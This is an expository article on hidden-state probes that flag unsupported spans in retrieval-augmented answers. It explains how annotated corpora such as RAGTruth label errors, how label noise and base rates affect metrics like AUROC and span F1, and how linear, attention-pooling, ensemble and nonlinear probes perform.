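# Hidden-state probes for detecting unsupported spans in retrieval-augmented answers

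## What a hidden-state probe reads and what counts as ungrounded

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers from supplied documents as well as from what it learned in training. A search system finds passages relevant to a user's question, and software puts them into the model's prompt with the question. The answer can still contain claims that the passages contradict or never make. RAGTruth is a public corpus of retrieval-augmented answers in which people marked the unsupported words. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports that, in this corpus, GPT-4 went beyond its sources in 9.3% of answers and weaker models did so in more than half.

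One way of catching these errors is a hidden-state probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes an answer. From these it estimates the probability that a given token, sentence or whole answer lacks support in the documents. Training it requires answers in which annotators have marked the unsupported parts. Its main advantage is that it needs little computation, at most one extra pass of the text through a model. According to Rathmayr and colleagues, methods that sample several answers and measure how far they disagree need five to ten times as much computation as answering once.

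### From prompt to hidden states

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The input and answer form a single sequence, which typically contains the retrieved passages, the question, a marker such as "Response:", and the answer, in that order.

The model represents each token as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the vector in two steps. An attention step adds information from the token itself and the tokens before it, so the content of a passage can reach a word in the answer. A feed-forward step then adds a second vector, computed from that position alone. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute its probabilities for the next token.

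The two models in the earliest study discussed below each have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, so a 200-token answer produces 6,400 vectors containing about 26 million numbers. A probe reads a small selection of these vectors.

A token's hidden state depends only on the prompt and the answer up to that token. The only random step is sampling the next token from the model's probabilities. Anyone who has the model can therefore recover the hidden states for a saved answer by running the prompt and answer through it again, which takes a single pass for all positions and generates no text. In this process, called forced decoding, each next token comes from the existing text instead of the model's own choice. Research on probes relies heavily on forced decoding. It means that a dataset needs to store only text, annotators can take months to label it, and researchers can decide afterwards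 which layers to examine. The text can also come from a source other than the model being probed.

However, the recomputation must use the same prompt template and numeric precision in training and in use. Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally mismatched the precision, which lowered AUROC by between 0.02 and 0.16. AUROC is a ranking score (defined below) on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Grounded and true

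The classifier should look for lack of support, which is a different property from falsehood. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) shows the difference with a passage about a man named Deckard, who can now afford to buy his wife Iran a Nubian goat from Animal Row in Los Angeles. If a model's summary says Deckard is buying an animal for his wife, it is grounded, because the passage implies this in more specific terms. If the summary says he is buying a goat in Iran, it is ungrounded, because Iran is his wife and the shop is in Los Angeles. If it adds that the Nubian goat is a British domestic breed, that claim is correct but also ungrounded, because the passage doesn't mention where the breed comes from.

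So a statement is grounded when the supplied documents support it, whether or not it is true. If a retrieved page gives a wrong date and the answer repeats it, the answer is false but still grounded, and a probe for grounding should not flag it.

The two faulty goat summaries illustrate the standard division between intrinsic and extrinsic errors, which CH-Wang and colleagues take from *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022). An intrinsic error contradicts the documents, as the claim that the goat was bought in Iran does. An extrinsic error is a statement that the documents neither support nor contradict, such as the remark about the breed. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that extrinsic statements may be correct and even helpful, but most researchers are wary of them because they can't be checked against the source.

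The terminology varies. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) includes inconsistency with the training data in its definition of "extrinsic", which would make the label depend on a particular model's training data. "Factuality" sometimes means agreement with the source and sometimes agreement with the world, and "hallucination" is used for both ungrounded and false statements.

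In *RAGognizer* (2026), Ridder, Lessel and Schilling distinguish parametric knowledge, which is fixed in a model's weights during training, from contextual knowledge, which is present only in the prompt. A company's chatbot answers mostly from contextual knowledge, such as internal rules or recent figures that no training run included. The weights are not a reliable source for such answers, so a sentence that rests on them alone, without support from the documents, is a fault even when it happens to be right. This standard can be too strict in other settings. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *CORTEX* that their token-level detector can flag useful background in an open-ended assistant. The information about the breed in the Deckard summary, for example, might have been useful to a reader.

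### The linear probe

The simplest probe takes one hidden state **h** and computes

p = σ(**w**·**h** + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here **w** is a list of weights as long as **h**. The product **w**·**h** multiplies each component of the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. The probe then adds b and applies the logistic function σ (also called the sigmoid), which converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 parameters, counting b. One can picture **w** as a direction in the space of hidden states, with the probe measuring how far along it a token's hidden state lies.

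Training chooses **w** and b from labelled examples. Each token in an annotated answer has a label y, which is 1 if the token is in an ungrounded span (one that annotators marked as unsupported or contradicted) and 0 otherwise. Training minimizes the sum of −log p over the ungrounded tokens and −log(1 − p) over the grounded ones. An ungrounded token adds about 0.1 to this sum if the probe gives it 0.9 and about 2.3 if the probe gives it 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most. Basic gradient descent changes **w** in proportion to (y − p)**h**, which moves **w** towards the hidden states of ungrounded tokens that score too low and away from those of grounded tokens that score too high.

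Unlike fine-tuning, probing leaves the language model unchanged. Ridder and colleagues depart from this method by training the detector and parts of the language model together.

Rathmayr and colleagues use a linear probe because it can recover only information that already lies along some direction in the hidden states. A classifier with several layers may work out the answer itself, making it hard to separate what the model had encoded from what the classifier added. However, even a linear probe has thousands of adjustable weights and can memorize a small set of examples. A good score on new answers from the same dataset shows only that some direction separates the marked tokens from the rest in similar data. That direction may track lack of support or something that tends to accompany it.

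### Scoring a detector of rare errors

A threshold converts the probe's probabilities into flags. Recall is the share of ungrounded items that the probe flags, precision is the share of flagged items that are ungrounded, and the false-alarm rate is the share of grounded items that the probe flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high.

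Most tokens in most answers are grounded, so even a probe with a fairly low false-alarm rate can flag more grounded tokens than ungrounded ones. If 5% of 10,000 tokens are ungrounded, a probe with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate catches 400 of the 500 ungrounded tokens but also flags 950 of the 9,500 grounded ones. Only 400 of the 1,350 flagged tokens are ungrounded, which gives a precision of about 30% and an F1 of 0.43.

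The 5% is realistic. In the RAGTruth answers that *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) uses for testing, 673 of 11,914 tokens (5.6%) are marked as ungrounded. *BALTO* (2026) reports a lower share, 2.77% of an average answer, in a pilot study with the model Qwen3-8B on financial questions. In another of Gupta and Buscaldi's test sets, which consists of answers by the very small model TinyLlama, well over half the tokens are ungrounded.

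Two further measures need no threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn ungrounded item scores above a randomly drawn grounded one, so it doesn't depend on how rare ungrounded items are. Average precision (AP) does depend on their rarity. To compute it, one sorts all items from highest score to lowest, finds the share of ungrounded items in the list up to and including each ungrounded item, and averages those shares. If the only ungrounded items rank first and fourth, AP is the mean of 1/1 and 2/4, or 0.75. A random ordering gives an AP roughly equal to the share of ungrounded items, so the baseline varies between datasets.

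AUROC and AP can move in opposite directions. Furumai and colleagues adapted an early probe design called SAPLMA to single tokens and tested it on two datasets, using hidden states from three models. On RAGTruth, its AUROC was about 0.88 and its AP between 0.39 and 0.42. On HalluRAG, AUROC fell to between 0.76 and 0.81, while AP rose to between 0.62 and 0.69. The probe ranked tokens worse on HalluRAG, but its flags were more often right. Ungrounded tokens are common in HalluRAG because every token in a sentence labeled ungrounded counts as ungrounded. This raises the AP expected by chance. In the same experiments, a score that performed no better than chance had an AP of about 0.05 on RAGTruth and 0.27 on HalluRAG.

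The unit of scoring matters for the same reason. Token-level scoring evaluates each token separately, while response-level scoring counts a whole answer as ungrounded if any part of it is. By the response-level rule, 34.9% of answers in the RAGTruth test set are ungrounded. A detector with the same 80% recall and 10% false-alarm rate would reach 81% precision there, without being any better at telling the two classes apart. F1 also depends on the base rate. Where 70% of answers are ungrounded, flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.82.

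The span is a unit between the token and the answer. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) found that ungrounded spans in RAGTruth have a median length of six to eight tokens, depending on the model that wrote the answer. Counting tokens gives a long span more weight than a short one, even if the short one is a wrong dose or date. CH-Wang and colleagues therefore compute F1 over spans with partial credit. Recall is the average fraction of each marked span that the probe flags, and precision is the average fraction of each flagged span that is marked.

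### From probes for truth to probes for grounding

The method began as a way to tell true statements from false ones. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) gave two language models 6,084 short statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, with no documents attached. They trained a small neural network on the resulting hidden states to separate true statements from false, and named the method SAPLMA, for Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations. They always tested it on a topic left out of training. Half the statements were true, and average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for one model and 83% for the other. Azaria and Mitchell set aside the case of a model that departs from a given text. A probe on a statement without a source text could hardly address that case, because the statement can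 only be compared with what the weights encode. In December 2023 CH-Wang and colleagues took up that case. They had Llama 2 13B write news summaries, dialogue replies and restaurant descriptions from supplied material, and trained probes on the hidden states to find the spans that annotators had marked as unsupported.

Truth probes have had a mixed record since. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, closely reproduced SAPLMA's results but found that generalizing to statements a model had written itself remained hard. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reviews work by other researchers who found that SAPLMA's classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements, which a classifier that tracked truth would handle correctly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a way to reconcile these results, in which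 the hidden states contain several truth directions, some general and others specific to one domain.

The same doubt applies to probes for grounding, perhaps more strongly, because ungrounded spans are more common in some tasks, in longer answers, in certain kinds of wording, and where the model's next-token prediction was uncertain. A probe could score well by detecting any of these. Its usefulness therefore depends on where in the model the signal is, how many labelled answers are needed to find it, and whether the signal reflects missing support or only something correlated with it.

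## How unsupported spans are labelled and turned into training targets

The labels largely determine what a probe learns to detect. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the corpus used in much of the work on these probes, includes an answer about preparing for an ultrasound. The retrieved passage recommends weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy for good 3D pictures and adds that the best ones come between weeks 24 and 30. The model advised booking the scan "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The annotator marked the quoted words as a conflict with the passage, citing the mismatch with weeks 24 to 30.

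### From marked characters to a training target

Datasets usually store such a mark as a range of character positions. This one runs from character 45 up to, but not including, character 103, counting from zero at the start of the model's sentence.

A token-level probe needs one label per token instead. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can output which characters each token covers. A common rule gives the label 1 to every token that overlaps the marked range and 0 to all others. Many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word itself, so the token for "between" starts at character 44, one position before the mark. A rule that required tokens to lie wholly inside the range would label it 0. Tokenizers also differ in how they cut up numbers and rare words, so the same span can produce different numbers of positive examples for different models.

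This conversion discards the type of error and the annotator's reason. It also treats all eleven words as equally ungrounded, including "of" and "the", although the passage supports most of them. Either changing "best" to "good" or changing 20 to 24 and 32 to 30 would make the sentence grounded, but the labels don't record these alternatives.

For a response-level probe, the token labels are then combined into one label, which is 1 if any token is labelled 1. Rathmayr and colleagues prepare their training data this way. An answer with one wrong number therefore gets the same label as an answer that is mostly invented. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies the same rule to RAGTruth's question-answering part and acknowledges that it does not use the type or severity of the errors. The rule also discards the number of errors, although RAGTruth's ungrounded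 answers contain 1.9 marked spans on average.

The rule also magnifies some labelling mistakes. If annotators wrongly marked 2% of grounded sentences as unsupported, and these mistakes were independent, about 18% of fully grounded ten-sentence answers would be labelled "ungrounded". A missed error makes the whole answer's label wrong only if the annotators caught no other error in that answer.

### RAGTruth

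Niu and colleagues assembled 2,965 prompts for three tasks:

- **Question answering** (989 prompts): everyday questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web-search questions, each with three retrieved passages.
- **Data-to-text writing** (1,033 prompts): an objective description of a restaurant or nightlife business, based on structured Yelp data about matters such as parking and Wi-Fi and up to three customer reviews.
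- **Summarization** (943 prompts): a summary of a news article.

Six models from 2023 each wrote one answer to every prompt, which gave 17,790 answers. Niu and colleagues drew 150 prompts at random from each task and used the 2,700 answers to those prompts as the test set. The other 15,090 answers are for training. Both sets include answers from all six models.

Annotators sorted each span into one of four categories. An evident conflict directly contradicts the source, for example with a wrong number or a misspelled name. A subtle conflict changes the meaning, such as by substituting a term that implies something more serious. Evident baseless information is invented detail, while subtle baseless information adds an inference or a sentiment that the source doesn't justify. Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in question answering.

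Some labels reflect decisions that another team might have made differently. Information missing from the source, such as the name of a local officer, counts as ungrounded even if it may be true. Several models treat an empty field in the Yelp data as "no", which Niu and colleagues label as evident baseless information. They also flag both kinds of span so that users can exclude them, but a probe trained on the standard labels learns these conventions.

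The share of answers with at least one marked span varies widely between models. The whole-corpus figures below are calculated from counts in Niu et al., and the test-set figures come from Rathmayr et al.

| Model that wrote the answers | Whole corpus | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 13.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 47.0% | 38.0% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 56.6% | 46.0% |
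| Llama 2 7B chat | 61.8% | 50.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 65.9% | 55.8% |
| All six | 43.1% | 34.9% |

The share of responses with unsupported spans depends as much on the task as on the model. In the test set, it ranges from 17.8% for question answering to 64.3% for data-to-text writing. Across the whole corpus, GPT-4 made errors in 5% of its answers to questions and 28% of its business descriptions. A probe could exploit these differences between tasks and between models.

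Every rate in the table is lower in the test set than in the corpus. In question answering, the rate is 17.8% in the test set and 29.1% in the corpus, a difference that a random draw of 150 prompts would rarely produce. A probe is therefore trained on a set in which about 44.5% of answers are ungrounded and tested on one in which 34.9% are.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) points out that the corpus holds only one answer per model and prompt, generated partly at random. A label therefore describes only that answer, and the same model might have answered the same prompt correctly most of the time.

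According to Furumai and colleagues, RAGTruth is the only public retrieval-augmented benchmark in which people marked spans finely enough to evaluate single tokens. Many results therefore depend on its annotation conventions. Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge that a good score on RAGTruth's test set is not enough by itself to show that their probe tracks grounding, because the training and test labels follow the same convention.

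### How far annotators agree

Two annotators independently labelled each RAGTruth answer, and answers on which they differed considerably received a third review. The annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of spans. The span figure depends on how much overlap counts as agreement, which the description of the procedure does not specify.

CH-Wang and colleagues had asked their annotators to follow a stricter rule and mark only the smallest stretch of text that would have to change to make the response grounded. If the source says three consecutive strikes in bowling are called a turkey and the response says four, the annotator marks only "four". In the ultrasound answer, an annotator following this rule would mark one or two words instead of eleven, depending on the correction they had in mind.

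Seventeen annotators first labelled 50 examples per task, and the researchers revised the instructions after studying where the annotators disagreed. Three annotators then labelled each example, and a token received the label 1 if at least two of them had included it in a span. The data consist of 4,684 news summaries (28% contain an error), 924 dialogue replies (70%) and 4,998 restaurant descriptions (54%). The researchers chose the number of worked examples in each prompt to get a balance of good and bad responses, so these rates don't show how often the model normally errs.

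When annotators disagree about where a span starts or ends, a majority vote on each token decides. If one annotator marks "20 and 32", another marks "32 weeks" and the third marks nothing, only "32" gets a majority. The final span may therefore be one that no annotator marked.

To measure agreement on whole responses, CH-Wang and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

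Here P is the share of pairs of judgements that agree, and Pₑ is the share that would agree if the annotators kept their overall rates but assigned labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa was 0.39 for news summaries, 0.50 for dialogue and 0.55 for restaurant descriptions. If the annotators found errors in about 28% of the summaries, the rate in the final labels, chance agreement would be about 60%, and a kappa of 0.39 would mean that two annotators agreed on about three summaries in four. RAGTruth's 91.8% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.83, assuming that both annotators marked about 43% of answers.

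Another professional annotator studied the training annotations, practised with feedback, and then labelled the test responses. This annotator's response-level F1 against the majority labels was 0.89 for dialogue and 0.79 for restaurant descriptions, but only 0.55 for news summaries, where checking a claim means reading a whole article. The best probe reached 0.75 on the summaries. It may have detected errors that a tired reader overlooks, or it may have learned the labelling habits of the three annotators whose votes it was trained to predict.

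Annotators who agree that a sentence is wrong may still mark different words, and CH-Wang and colleagues found sizable variation of this kind despite detailed instructions. These differences affect scores heavily when spans are short. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *SOPO* that shifting a span of a few words by a single token can reduce its F1 from 1.0 to 0.2. They train a language model to write out the ungrounded spans, and stop correcting it on an example once its overlap with the marked spans exceeds a set threshold, such as an F1 of 0.6, so that it doesn't fit annotation mistakes.

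PsiloQA, another benchmark for finding spans, uses a stricter measure called intersection over union, which divides the amount of text in both the predicted and marked spans by the amount in either. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, 2026) reports a score of 0.724 for a fine-tuned detector on the English part of PsiloQA. A detector that flagged only "best" in the ultrasound answer would score 4/58, or 0.07, counted in characters, even though "best" is the word that makes the sentence wrong.

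### Labelling whole sentences

Labelling whole sentences avoids disputes about where an unsupported span starts and ends, but it gives a coarser training target. Ridder and Schilling (2024) use sentence labels in *The HalluRAG Dataset* for answers about recent events. They collected Wikipedia sentences whose references were all dated after 22 February 2024, so that the models they tested could not have learned the content in training. GPT-4o wrote a question about each sentence and copied out the answer. They then put each question into two prompts, one with the passage that contains the answer and one with unrelated Wikipedia text. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B answered the prompts, producing 19,731 usable sentences.

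GPT-4o also labelled each of these sentences by whether it conflicted with the passage, whether it was grounded in the passage, whether it contained factual information and whether it declined to give a clear answer. A fixed table converted these four labels, together with whether the prompt had contained the relevant passage, into "hallucinated", "non-hallucinated" or "invalid". GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on 97.8% of 274 sentences, and Ridder and Schilling considered the six mismatches debatable.

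When Furumai and colleagues applied these sentence labels to individual tokens, any correct words around an error also became positive examples. Errors may also be concentrated in prompts with unrelated text, in which case a probe could do well by detecting that the passage is unrelated to the question.

TRIVIA+ instead uses human labels and much longer documents. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built it from questions and reference texts in five existing datasets, including one on Covid-19. The texts average 9,300 characters and reach 94,000, while those in RAGTruth's question-answering part average 1,300. To find enough errors, the team kept questions on which a large commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, then had two smaller models answer the same questions.

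The annotators found this work hard. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time, so Chen and colleagues collected several votes per sentence. In the first third of the data, two annotators labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, a third and fourth also labelled it, then a fifth and sixth if necessary. For the rest, the researchers removed the weakest annotators and used three votes per sentence. Each answer takes the label of its worst sentence, and 35% of answers were labelled ungrounded.

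A language model labelling the same TRIVIA+ answers was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 97.8% for GPT-4o on HalluRAG. The models and instructions differed, but the TRIVIA+ task was also harder because the model had to find the evidence in a long text, while GPT-4o was given the relevant passage and the correct answer.

### Errors that annotators missed

Two annotators who both overlook an error count as agreeing, so RAGTruth's high agreement is only partial evidence that its labels are reliable. Two later re-annotations indicate that its annotators often overlooked errors together. The first, RAGTruth++, covers 408 test answers from question answering and summarization, and raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAGTruth++ and introduces the second, RAGTruth-Enhance, which covers 2,675 answers, nearly the whole test set.

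A language model judged every answer, and the researchers kept the original label wherever the model agreed with it. Two of the researchers independently reviewed the remaining 1,546 answers and discussed their disagreements. The new labels contain 1.68 times as many ungrounded answers and 3.1 times as many spans as the old ones. The reviewers found at least one error in 676 answers where the original annotators had marked nothing, which is roughly four in ten of the answers that the original labels treat as clean.

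Some of the missed errors are easy to see once pointed out. One source reports 100 sick people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another names a plaintiff Joe Doe, which the model changed to the more familiar John Doe. Numerical and logical errors like the first make up 25% of the 3,540 added spans. Generalizations that go beyond the source are the largest group, at 39%, and another 18% are inferences that the model presented as facts.

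The last two groups leave more room for judgement, so part of the increase may come from a stricter standard rather than from oversights. The reviewers also knew that every case they saw was disputed. But errors that both the language model and the original annotators missed are still unmarked. A check of 70 undisputed answers found over 98% of them correct, which suggests that few such errors remain, at least by the reviewers' standard. The increase itself is therefore more certain than its exact size, a factor of 1.68, and both re-annotations found far more errors than the original labels contain.

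### What missed errors do to scores and training

When a probe flags a real error that annotators missed, the flag counts as a false alarm. Suppose an evaluation set has 10,000 tokens, of which annotators marked 500 as ungrounded and overlooked another 300. A probe that flags 80% of all ungrounded tokens and 5% of grounded ones will flag 640 ungrounded tokens and 460 grounded ones. Only 400 of these 1,100 flags match the labels, so the measured precision is 36% instead of the true 58%. The measured false-alarm rate is 7.4% instead of 5%.

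LettuceDetect, a text classifier fine-tuned on RAGTruth's spans, shows this effect. On the original test labels, Dong and colleagues list response-level precision of 77% and 80% for its two sizes, with recall of 76% and 78%. On RAGTruth-Enhance, Yu and colleagues measured a precision of 91%, which means many of the false alarms counted under the original labels were correct, but its recall was only 55%. It missed most of the newly marked answers, either because their errors are harder to detect or because such errors were labelled as grounded in its training data.

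Whether missed errors damage training depends on which ones the annotators miss. Let p(**h**) be the probability that a token with hidden state **h** is ungrounded, and m(**h**) the probability that annotators overlook it if so. With no false marks, the labels teach the probe

p′(**h**) = (1 − m(**h**)) · p(**h**).

If annotators miss every error with the same probability m, a well-fitted probe's probabilities all shrink by the same factor. The probe then flags too few tokens at a threshold of 0.5 but still ranks them correctly, so its AUROC doesn't fall. If annotators mostly miss subtle errors, m is high for those errors, and the probe learns to score them like grounded text, which changes the ranking. The kinds of error that Yu and colleagues added suggest that RAGTruth is closer to the second case.

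To test the effect of wrong labels, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on the TRIVIA+ training set with 15% of its labels corrupted. The model's F1 on clean test labels fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.638. They write in their introduction that systematic labelling errors, as opposed to random ones, significantly hinder detection, but random flips produced the lowest of these scores. The experiment corrupted labels in both directions, whereas RAGTruth's errors are mainly omissions.

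Wrong test labels can also inflate a detector's score. When Chen and colleagues replaced the human test labels with a language model's, the F1 of a language model prompted with three examples rose from 0.692 to 0.929, presumably because the detector and the labeller made similar mistakes. Results on machine-labelled test sets therefore need a human check of the labels, such as the small one done for HalluRAG.

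### A signal before or after the marked span

Even a perfectly placed label may not coincide with the hidden states that reveal the error, because a hidden state is computed only from the words up to that point. When the model had written "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy", its advice was still grounded, since the passage recommends those weeks. The conflict arose with the word "best", nine words after "between". RAGTruth's labels nevertheless train the probe to give a high score from "between" onwards. The probe can do this only if the hidden state already shows that the model is heading for an error, or if it relies on some cue unrelated to this error.

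CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the signal may appear before the labelled error or after it. The hidden state at "the" produces the probabilities for the next word, so if "good" and "best" are about equally likely, the uncertainty is present at "the". A minimal span would cover only "best", and the training label at "the" would be 0. The signal may also appear once the model has processed the wrong word and can compare it with the passage through attention. If this happens after the end of the span, those positions are also labelled 0.

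In either case, training lowers the probe's score at positions that carry evidence of the error. Evaluation has the same bias, because it counts a flag one token early as a false alarm. For software that interrupts the model before it writes the wrong word, an early flag could be more useful than one on the word itself.

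## How the probes work, from one token's activations to a flagged span

Evidence of an error can appear a few words before or after the error, so it matters how much of the answer a probe reads. The simplest design uses the activations of one token at one layer. More complex designs combine activations from several tokens or layers, or replace the linear probe's weighted sum with a small neural network or a set of decision trees.

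### From one token to many

CH-Wang and colleagues began with the linear probe described earlier, p = σ(**w**·**h** + b), on Llama 2 13B. They trained a separate probe on the output of each attention step and each feed-forward step in the model's 40 layers, which gave them 80 probes. They chose the best one using validation data, labelled answers set aside for this purpose.

A one-token probe can use earlier words only to the extent that the model's own attention has carried information about them into the current vector. The attention-pooling probe reads the earlier vectors directly. At token i, it takes a weighted average of all the answer's hidden states so far:

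**h̄**ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ **h**ⱼ, with αᵢⱼ = exp(**q**·**h**ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(**q**·**h**ₖ),

where both sums run from the first answer token to token i. The probe's score is then σ(**w**·**h̄**ᵢ). The new element is **q**, a second list of learned weights, which determines how much each token contributes. The exponential makes every contribution positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The probe has about twice as many parameters as a linear one.

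Suppose an answer has three tokens so far, with **q**·**h** values of 0, 2 and 0. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 1, so the middle token receives 79% of the weight. If ten more tokens follow, each with a **q**·**h** of 0, its share falls to 38%. A strong signal therefore fades gradually over the following tokens. This helps when the evidence comes before the marked words, but it can keep the score high after an error has ended. The current token gets no extra weight for being the latest, because **q** is the same at every position.

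For response-level detection, CH-Wang and colleagues pooled over the whole answer and trained the probe on one label per answer.

Their most complex design is an ensemble, which combines the outputs of all 80 probes:

p = σ(Σ β_{l,m} · p_{l,m}),

where l is the layer and m is the step within it. They first trained the individual probes and froze them, then fitted one weight β per probe. An ensemble of this kind should help if different layers carry evidence of different errors.

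### Small nonlinear classifiers

A linear probe can't capture every pattern because it measures a token's position along only one direction. Suppose that, along some direction, grounded tokens lie near 0, contradictions near −1 and invented details near +1. No single cut-off separates both kinds of error from the grounded tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, can separate them by computing several weighted sums, setting the negative ones to zero and combining the results. If z is the position along that direction, max(0, z − 0.5) + max(0, −z − 0.5) is about 0.5 for both kinds of error and 0 for grounded tokens. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that an MLP could learn to detect different types of error in this way, though none of their three main designs is an MLP.

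Ridder and Schilling trained an MLP with three intermediate layers, of 256, 128 and 64 units, on the sentences in HalluRAG. It took as input a vector from each sentence's last token, and its highest test accuracy across the language models they tried was 75%. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, an MLP of this shape has about 1.09 million parameters, more than 250 times as many as a linear probe.

Boosted decision trees are another nonlinear option. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual components of the hidden state, such as whether the 812th exceeds 0.3, and outputs a score. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors that remain. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026), an open-source toolkit for detecting unsupported answers, applies CatBoost, a widely used boosting program, to hidden states averaged over tokens with equal weight.

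### Training when ungrounded tokens are rare

CH-Wang and colleagues trained their token-level probes with the loss described earlier, which weights every token equally. If only 5% of tokens are ungrounded, the probe can achieve a low loss by giving almost every token a low score.

A common remedy is to multiply the loss on ungrounded tokens by a constant c:

L = −Σ [c · yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)], with c = N₀/N₁,

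where N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of grounded and ungrounded tokens in the training set. Furumai and colleagues use this weighting for tokens. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, use it for whole answers. If 5% of tokens are ungrounded, c is 19, and the two classes have equal total weight.

The weighting also changes what the output means. If a token's true probability of being ungrounded is r, a well-fitted probe now gives it the score

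p = cr / (cr + 1 − r).

With c = 19, a token with a 5% risk gets a score of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 flags every token whose risk is above average. The formula preserves the order of the tokens, so AUROC and average precision don't change if the probe fits well. A user who needs actual probabilities can recover them with r = p / (p + c(1 − p)).

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) uses focal loss, which reduces the influence of tokens that the probe already scores well. In its usual form, focal loss multiplies each token's loss by (1 − pₜ)^γ, where pₜ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. With γ = 2, a token classified correctly with 90% confidence keeps 1% of its loss, while one misclassified with the same confidence keeps 81%. Liang and Wang also add a term that scores each annotated span as a whole and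 another that penalizes high scores spread over many tokens. Focal loss carries a risk in a corpus like RAGTruth, where annotators overlooked many errors. If the probe correctly gives an unmarked error a high score, that score counts as a mistake, and focal loss gives the faulty label extra weight.

### Scoring spans with partial credit

CH-Wang and colleagues evaluate spans with the partial-credit F1 introduced earlier. Recall is the average fraction of each marked span that is flagged, and precision is the average fraction of each flagged span that is marked.

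Suppose annotators marked an invented clause of eight tokens and a wrong date of one token. The probe flags six tokens of the clause and the two grounded tokens after it, but misses the date. Recall is the mean over the two marked spans, (6/8 + 0)/2, or 0.375. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and F1 is 0.50. Counting single tokens instead would give a recall of 6/9 and an F1 of 0.71, because the missed date is only one of the nine marked tokens.

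Fragmented flags distort the measure. If the probe flags one isolated grounded token elsewhere in the answer, that token counts as a flagged span with no overlap, and precision in the example falls from 0.75 to 0.375. If a probe flags several separate pieces of one marked span, each piece counts as a fully correct span, which raises precision without finding any more errors.

### Results on answers by Llama 2 13B

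CH-Wang and colleagues used 70% of their annotated responses for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. Their best results came from the ensemble of attention-pooling probes. The table compares the ensemble with the professional annotator described in the previous section and with random guessing at a rate tuned to maximize F1.

| F1 | News summaries | Dialogue | Restaurant descriptions |
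|---|---|---|---|
| Whole responses: ensemble probe | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Whole responses: expert annotator | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Whole responses: random guessing | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Spans: ensemble probe | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Spans: expert annotator | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Spans: random guessing | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

The probe outscored the expert on whole responses in all three tasks. On spans, it did better for summaries, equally well for restaurant descriptions and slightly worse for dialogue. Some of its lead may come from having learned the annotators' labelling habits.

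The probe's highest span F1, 0.81 for dialogue, is only 0.06 above random guessing, while its 0.56 for restaurant descriptions is 0.43 above. Random guessing scores higher on dialogue because annotators marked a larger share of the text. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, and its precision equals the marked share. If random guessing is scored as flagging everything, its F1 of 0.75 on dialogue implies that about 60% of the text was marked, and its 0.13 on restaurant descriptions implies about 7%. The restaurant result is therefore much better evidence that the probe can locate an error within an answer.

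The simplest design, a linear probe on one token at one layer, already had span F1 scores of 0.52, 0.77 and 0.54, so pooling and ensembling together added between 0.02 and 0.04. An ensemble of linear probes did about as well as the best single pooling probe, which suggests that using more layers can partly replace using more tokens. For whole responses, the ensemble beat the best single pooling probe by 0.01 or 0.02, a difference that was not statistically significant. CH-Wang and colleagues found no evidence that different layers reveal different kinds of error.

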